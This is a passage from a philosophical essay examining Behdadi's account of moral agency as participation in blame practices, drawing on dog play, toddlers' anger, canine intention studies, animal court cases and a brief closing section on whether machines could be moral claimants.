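One objection is that dogs cannot explain themselves when blamed, whereas humans typically do. Behdadi replies that much human explanation is wordless. In the food line, for example, one person can ask for a reason by glaring, and the other can give one by raising their palms. Canids also vary their responses according to the other animal's age, attention and past behavior, and are slower to forgive repeated dishonest signals, so Behdadi denies that their exchanges are rigid reflexes.

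This reply is convincing for simple excuses, because "I didn't mean it" can be conveyed without words. It is much less convincing for justifications, such as "I pushed you because a car was coming", which cite a fact that the other person may have missed. The stranger in the food line could also say more if the raised palms were not enough. Dogs may therefore engage in one part of moral exchange but not the rest, which is compatible with Behdadi's view that agency comes in degrees.

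The objection from desert concerns the theory itself. Many philosophers think that nobody deserves blame without some control over what they do and some knowledge of why it matters, so acting in line with a norm is not enough. Behdadi remarks that insisting on conscious evaluation may simply assume the capacity-focused approach, but still takes the objection seriously as an attack on the alternative. Behdadi replies that blame can be justified by what it achieves, since it shows others which moves the group accepts and trains the young to take part.

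Behdadi also cites research suggesting that human moral judgment is largely automatic. The law professor Taimie Bryant relies on the same research in *What If Animals Are Moral Agents?*, which describes an experiment by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. Participants judged a case of consensual, protected sex between siblings. Most called it wrong, and when the experimenters showed that the participants' reasons did not apply, they still called it wrong but could not explain why.

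These findings weaken the claim that moral agents normally reflect before they judge. The ability to reflect may still matter, since Haidt's participants looked for reasons and felt they needed some. Also, chasing off a cheat can be useful without the cheat deserving it. Behdadi concedes that the reply does not settle the matter, and anyone who thinks moral agency implies deserving blame can still reject the first premise.

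Delon considers a compromise based on Gary Watson's distinction between attributability and accountability. An act is attributable to someone if it reflects well or badly on their character, and they are accountable for it if others may demand that they answer for it. On this view, a dog can be brave or vicious without owing anyone an explanation. Delon favours the compromise partly because seeing animals as culpable could harm them, citing evidence that people give less moral standing to animals they perceive as harmful. But the compromise leaves out the demands that dogs seem to make on each other, which Behdadi finds most important in play.

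### Agency by degrees

Simoneau-Gilbert reaches a similar conclusion about animals with a different argument. On this view, moral agency is a set of capacities that develop gradually, and a being can have some agency without being responsible for anything. Anyone who sets a threshold for agency has to say when a child crosses it, and any particular age looks arbitrary. Treating agency as a matter of degree avoids this problem. Even infants, who become distressed when others are in distress, have some access to the fact that suffering is bad, and so have the lowest degree of agency.

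Behdadi excludes such infants, since they are wholly exempt from praise and blame. Simoneau-Gilbert's more generous view sets a lower standard for agency. If catching another's distress is enough, knowing that a rat is a moral agent does little to help us decide how to treat it when it bites. Behdadi's narrower concept is more informative because it implies that others can address the agent and expect a response.

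Behdadi and Simoneau-Gilbert largely agree about social animals, though Simoneau-Gilbert puts anger at the centre. Animals that can recognise intentional harm and form relationships come to expect decent treatment from each other, and they express this expectation by getting angry when a companion hurts them. One objection is that they merely predict how others will behave and are frustrated when the prediction fails, as we are when a printer doesn't print. Simoneau-Gilbert answers that animals also reconcile, which we don't do with printers. The morning after a vicious fight, for example, the chimpanzee Gordo approached his opponent Willy B with friendly panting and offered him his fingers and toes. Still, Simoneau-Gilbert admits that Gordo may only have been signalling that he would not bite again. The same doubt applies to Behdadi's reading of reconciliation in dogs as remorse.

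### Animal agents in court

Whether animals are moral agents matters in American law because courts have refused to treat animals as legal persons, including Happy, an elephant living alone at the Bronx Zoo, on the ground that anyone with rights must also be able to bear duties. Advocates usually reply that infants have rights without duties. Bryant instead suggests challenging the premise that animals are not moral agents. She finds evidence in hearings about "potentially dangerous" dogs in Los Angeles, where a legal clinic at UCLA handled about 100 complaints over four years.

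One case concerned Nina, a dog who ran out of a garage and bit a two-year-old in the face. According to Bryant, she pulled back almost in mid-bite, then crept forward, low to the ground and whimpering. Her owner and the child's grandmother took this for remorse. A sceptic would call it appeasement, as with the dog beside the chewed newspaper. Her restraint is better evidence than her whimpering, and more relevant to a hearing, because it bears on how dangerous she is whether or not she felt sorry.

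Bryant defines moral agency as acting on prosocial values such as empathy and loyalty. Behdadi's concept is closer to what the courts want, because a participant in a responsibility practice answers to others' expectations. But the dogs in Behdadi's evidence answer mainly to other dogs, and Behdadi leaves open how far their practices include humans. The two accounts differ on another of Bryant's cases, a dog called K who killed a rabbit and seemed pleased about it. Bryant suggests that K could be a moral agent whose hunting drive overcame his empathy. On Behdadi's account it is hard to see what K did wrong, since he and the rabbit shared no responsibility practice.

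Bryant doubts that arguments about agency will persuade judges who fear that recognising one animal would mean recognising them all. Even if they did, the animals might not benefit. Medieval courts, for example, tried animals with defence lawyers and witnesses, and punished those they convicted as they punished people.

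## Angry toddlers, dogs and those who cannot speak: making moral claims on others

In the evidence on play, dogs respond mainly to other dogs. In the 2024 article on blame, Behdadi discusses the anger that small children and dogs direct at adult humans, and imagines two cases. In the first, three-year-old Nour watches her parent bake a cake and asks to lick the frosting off the beaters. He promises to give them to her when he has finished mixing, but then rinses them in the sink out of habit. Nour pouts, frowns and cries angrily at him. In the second, a dog named Molly is resting on a couch when a visitor reaches for her head. She ducks and licks her snout, then pins back her ears and tries to deflect his hand. When he keeps reaching, she growls, and finally snarls and snaps at the air.

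Most philosophers would say that Nour and Molly are not moral agents because they are not fit targets of blame. Behdadi accepts that they are exempt from most blame, but denies that this excludes them from moral agency. A moral exchange has a claimant, who blames someone or makes a demand, and a defendant, who has to answer. Nour might be able to make a claim on her parent even if it would be unfair to hold her to the same standards. Taking the participant stance toward someone can therefore mean seeing them as answerable to us or as someone we may have to answer to.

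Whether Nour's parent deserves her anger is a separate question. Jennifer Herdt, in the journal *Zygon*, observes that other social animals also react emotionally when someone violates their expectations, while humans sometimes ask whether such reactions are justified. Behdadi does not require a claimant to ask this.

### Blame or frustration?

The philosopher David Shoemaker says that babies and bears get angry too, but may only be frustrated at not getting what they want. The same may be true of Nour, who wanted frosting, and Molly, who wanted to be left alone.

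Behdadi's reply relies on an account of blame as a communicative emotion. In *Blame, Communication, and Morally Responsible Agency*, the philosopher Coleen Macnamara asks how resentment can be communicative when people often keep it to themselves. She answers that a message differs from the act of sending it. A "No Trespassing" sign is a message even while it sits in the garage, because it has a content and the function of getting people to act on it. A thing's function is an effect that earlier things of its kind often had and that helps explain why such things still exist, as pumping blood does for hearts. Resentment represents someone as having done wrong, and its function is to get that person to feel guilty and make amends. Making amends has helped hold moral communities together, and people who grow up in those communities learn to care about wrongs and so to resent them. Blame can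 therefore "seek" an apology even if the angry person has no such aim, so the account can apply to a three-year-old's anger.

Behdadi therefore distinguishes blame from frustration by what ends them. Blame should subside when the other person acknowledges it, and frustration when the obstacle is gone. A driver who kicks a log blocking the road wants it gone, and would be terrified if it responded. Behdadi expects Nour to stay angry if her parent laughs at her or sends her to her room, but to calm down if he says he is sorry he forgot. Molly kills or avoids mosquitoes, but she gave the visitor several warnings before she snapped. He could respond to her by backing away, lowering his head and speaking softly. The two kinds of anger can also occur together, as when a student in a library resents a noisy visitor and is frustrated at losing concentration.

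The test is sensible, but it does not follow from Macnamara's account alone. A "No Trespassing" sign stays up whether or not people obey it, so a message can have the function of getting a response without changing once it gets one. Behdadi therefore needs evidence about how the anger of children and dogs ends.

If Nour calms down when her parent apologises, frustration is a poor explanation for her anger, because an apology will not bring back the frosting that went down the drain. Researchers would still have to compare an apology with a hug or a biscuit, since children also stop crying when someone comforts or distracts them. Behdadi cites studies in which young children appreciated apologies and considered people's intentions when judging them, so the case that Nour is making a moral claim is fairly good.

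Molly's case is harder. When the visitor backs away, he both responds to her and removes the obstacle, so we would expect the same result whether she blames him or is just frustrated. Her growl could also be a threat. Threats are communicative, can escalate, and stop when the target retreats, but an animal can threaten someone without accusing them. In a footnote to *Inadequate Agency and Appropriate Anger*, Brandenburg (2019) suggests that a person's anger at a dog probably conveys only a threat or a command. The same could be true of a dog's anger at a person. It would help to know whether Molly relaxes sooner when a visitor backs off apologetically than when he backs off just as far because his phone has rung.

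### Can dogs tell an accident from a tease?

If dogs blame people, they should react differently to someone who deliberately withholds food than to someone who fails to deliver it. Behdadi cites two studies that tested this, both based on a method psychologists had already used with infants and chimpanzees.

Schünemann, Keller and colleagues (2021), in *Dogs distinguish human intentional and unintentional action*, tested 51 pet dogs. An experimenter fed each dog through a gap in a transparent partition, then withheld the food in three ways. She pulled the treat away and said "ha-ha!" (teasing), dropped it and said "oops!" (clumsy), or found the gap closed and said "oh!" (blocked). The treat always ended up on her side, and the dog could walk round to get it. The dogs were slowest to approach when she had withheld the food on purpose. On average, the teasing condition accounted for 43% of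 their total waiting time, the clumsy one for 32% and the blocked one for 25%. Schünemann and colleagues acknowledge that the dogs may have reacted to her tone of voice, or may have learned at home that food someone snatches away is off limits.

In *Unwilling or unable?*, Völter, Lonardo and colleagues (2023) fenced the experimenter off from the dogs and had her stay silent with a neutral face. In their first experiment, 48 dogs each had twelve 30-second trials. The dogs stayed near her longer and looked away less when she kept dropping the food than when she teased them. But they spent the most time away when a panel blocked the feeding holes, although nobody was teasing them. Leaving therefore seems to depend at least partly on how likely the food is to arrive. Sitting or lying down was the only behaviour that was more common in the teasing condition than in both of the others.

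In the second experiment, another 48 dogs watched one person tease and a different person fumble. They again reacted differently to the two, but showed no clear preference afterwards. When the dogs could approach either person, 47% of those that approached anyone went first to the fumbler, and when both people pointed at bowls, the dogs chose the fumbler's bowl 46% of the time. Neither figure differs significantly from chance. The dogs may have had too little experience of the two people, and both people had given them the same number of treats. Still, there is no sign that the dogs held the teasing against the person who did it.

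Both studies support a claim Behdadi needs, that dogs distinguish between similar human actions performed with different intentions. Völter and colleagues say only that dogs act "as if" they understood the intentions, since learned associations could produce the same behaviour. Neither study shows that dogs blame people. The researchers measured waiting, moving away and sitting down, not anger, and a dog that sits may be begging or trying to appease someone. Nine-month-old infants also react more impatiently to an adult who withholds a toy than to one who drops it, and few people would call that blame. To blame someone, a dog would have to protest, and its protest would have to depend on how the person answered.

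### Shared skills and unequal burdens

Even if Nour's anger is blame, McKenna's theory implies that she can be a claimant only if she is also a fit defendant, because both positions require the same skills. For instance, to recognise that her parent has broken a promise, Nour must know something about what keeping one involves.

Behdadi concedes that the basic skills are the same, but denies that any two people must therefore be equally answerable to each other. Blame should be intelligible to its target, and it should be fair, because other people's anger hurts. If someone puts warm cookies on the table and tells everyone to wait half an hour, a toddler will find this much harder than an adult will. Taking one shows little about her regard for others, so it would be unfair to blame her as one would the adult. A dog that jumps on a guest may not understand why the guest is angry, or may be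 too excited to stop even if it does. A human who offends a dog can ask someone or read a book about how dogs greet each other. Behdadi calls toddlers and dogs "claimant-heavy" participants.

This answers the claim that responsibility must be equal. But if Nour understands promises well enough to blame her parent for breaking one, the parent can presumably hold her to an easy promise of her own. She owes less than her parent does, but she still owes something. Behdadi also suggests that some beings may make claims on others without being answerable to claims themselves, which is much harder to defend if making claims and answering them require the same skills.

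Behdadi could have conceded less. The cookie example identifies a skill that matters mainly for those who are blamed, since a child who cannot resist a cookie can still object when someone takes hers. Macnamara adds that a fit target of blame must be able to feel guilt, because guilt is part of the response that blame is meant to elicit, but it is not obvious that a claimant must be able to feel it too. However, Macnamara also thinks that people resent wrongs because they care about moral values. If so, claimants must care about moral values as well, and it is unclear whether Molly does.

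The defendant's position may also be less demanding than it looks. Brandenburg argues that we can reproach people whose moral abilities are immature or impaired without blaming them. To reproach someone is to tell them that they did something objectionable, without treating it as a sign of ill will. Brandenburg's example is Earl, a man with severe brain damage in a Louis Theroux documentary, who verbally abuses his mother after losing a video game. When Theroux says he should apologise, Earl replies that she doesn't care. Theroux looks pointedly at her, and Earl sees her crying, apologises and hugs her. Brandenburg admits that Earl may only have wanted Theroux to like him, but reproach often makes people notice harm they had missed.

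If so, Nour is a limited defendant, and adults can reproach her even when blaming her would be unfair. Molly's position probably depends on whom she is dealing with. Dogs at play seem to make demands on each other and respond to them, so a dog could be more a claimant than a defendant among humans but an equal among other dogs.

### The argument from moral patients

At the end of the 2024 article, Behdadi worries that adults who routinely ignore the claims of children and animals may become less morally perceptive. This worry is the main argument of the preprint on moral patients, where Behdadi calls claimants "addressors" and defendants "addressees". The argument has five steps:

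1. Seeing others as participants gives us a perspective on them that we cannot get in any other way.
2. We seem to need this perspective in order to notice some of what matters morally about moral patients.
3. So we have moral reasons not to give it up in our dealings with them.
4. Taking a wholly objective stance towards a moral patient means giving it up.
5. So we should avoid a wholly objective stance, and ascribe some moral agency to every moral patient.

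Other considerations can outweigh these reasons. Behdadi proposes that we see each patient as a possible claimant, not that we blame every patient.

Someone who takes what Behdadi calls the "you-perspective" when deciding how to treat a friend asks what the friend would say about the treatment, or how to justify it to them. Someone who takes the "it-perspective" asks what the friend needs to stay healthy, or what would make them happy. Both perspectives are useful, and people switch between them all the time. Behdadi objects that we often take only the it-perspective on animals, small children and people with severe disabilities, and so miss how they might judge us.

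Behdadi takes one example from Elizabeth Anderson's work on the campaign against American slavery. White abolitionists tended to present slaves as objects of pity, and the debate stayed on welfare and cruelty. Black abolitionists demanded respect, and Anderson credits this change in who was addressing whom with moving the debate beyond those issues. Behdadi also cites an experiment in which people judged themselves less flatteringly when they saw themselves from another person's perspective.

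Many moral patients cannot address anyone, but Behdadi thinks imagining that they address us is enough to produce the you-perspective. For example, parents can ask what their baby will think in twenty years of a decision they make today, and voters can ask what future generations would say to them.

Behdadi uses two real cases to illustrate how people come to take this perspective. Charlie Swenson, a nonverbal man with a cognitive disability, attended a United Nations meeting where delegates were drafting the convention on the rights of disabled people. He sat at the front of the room, facing the delegates, with his mother and assistants. According to a paper by Clifford that Behdadi cites, Swenson's presence conveyed needs that his mother and allies could not fully represent without him, and it prompted the delegates to revise the text. Behdadi thinks the delegates had begun to see themselves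 as answerable to him.

The other case is "start button" training. A trainer teaches a dog or a child to give a signal, such as resting the chin on a surface, to show that a medical examination or grooming session may go ahead. The learner controls when the procedure starts and stops. Trainers who use the method report that it encourages them to ask questions instead of giving commands.

### Does imagining a claim make an agent?

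These cases give some support to the second step, but mostly for beings who can respond. The Black abolitionists made their demands themselves, Swenson was in the room, and a dog can lift its chin. The cases don't show that imagined address works when the patient gives us no cues. A farmer who imagines what his hens would say to him has to make up their answers, and may imagine that they are grateful. He could find out that he is wrong by measuring their stress, but that belongs to the it-perspective. The evidence is also informal. Nobody knows what the delegates would have done if Swenson's mother had come alone, and trainers who choose start buttons may already have been considerate.

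The last step has a more serious problem, because even if we should avoid a wholly objective stance, it does not follow that every moral patient has some agency. Behdadi says that we can also imagine being addressed by the dead and people who never existed. A woman who asks what her late grandmother would think of her selling the family ring may decide more carefully, but her grandmother does not regain the ability to take part in a moral exchange. We can take the you-perspective whatever the other being's abilities, so imagining its claims makes us more attentive but is not, on its own, evidence of those abilities.

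Behdadi could reply that the conclusion concerns when we have reason to ascribe moral agency, in line with the 2020 paper with Munthe. But the thesis defines moral agency as a competence, which a newborn either has or lacks. We might therefore have good reasons to treat the newborn as a claimant even if doing so is only a useful fiction.

It is easier to accept the weaker conclusion that treating every moral patient as a possible claimant makes us more likely to notice those who really do address us. Behdadi makes this point too, adding that people whose protests are ignored or punished may turn to "unruly" behaviour or give up, which then seems to confirm that they had nothing to say. Start buttons could help us notice animals' claims. A dog can be trained to rest its chin on a surface to signal consent, and lifting its chin is then a refusal, not blame. But if the handler carries on after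 the dog lifts its chin, and the dog growls at him until he acknowledges the mistake, that would be some evidence of a claim.

### Machines as claimants

Behdadi's test for blame is too easy for a language model to pass. A model can write an indignant complaint and withdraw it after an apology, but it has learned from human writing in which complaints often end that way, so the pattern is poor evidence of anger. Behdadi describes blame as an emotion that typically comes with feelings and bodily sensations such as heat and tension. "Typically" leaves some room for blame without feeling, but defining machine blame by its function alone would be too broad, because a "No Trespassing" sign also has the function of getting a response without blaming anyone.

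A machine without feelings would have trouble qualifying as a defendant too, at least on Macnamara's account, because it could apologise but not feel guilty. Behdadi also counts excuses and amends as responses to blame, which would make it easier for a machine to qualify.

The preprint's argument covers only moral patients. Semler argues that a machine could be a moral agent without being conscious. If such a machine had no interests that mattered in their own right, the preprint's argument would give us no reason to imagine its claims. If it did have such interests, we would have the same reasons to listen to it as to a dog or a baby, but someone would first have to show that it had them, and Behdadi does not try to. It would also be harder to listen to a chatbot than to a dog, because a company can train a chatbot to complain about its treatment or never to complain.
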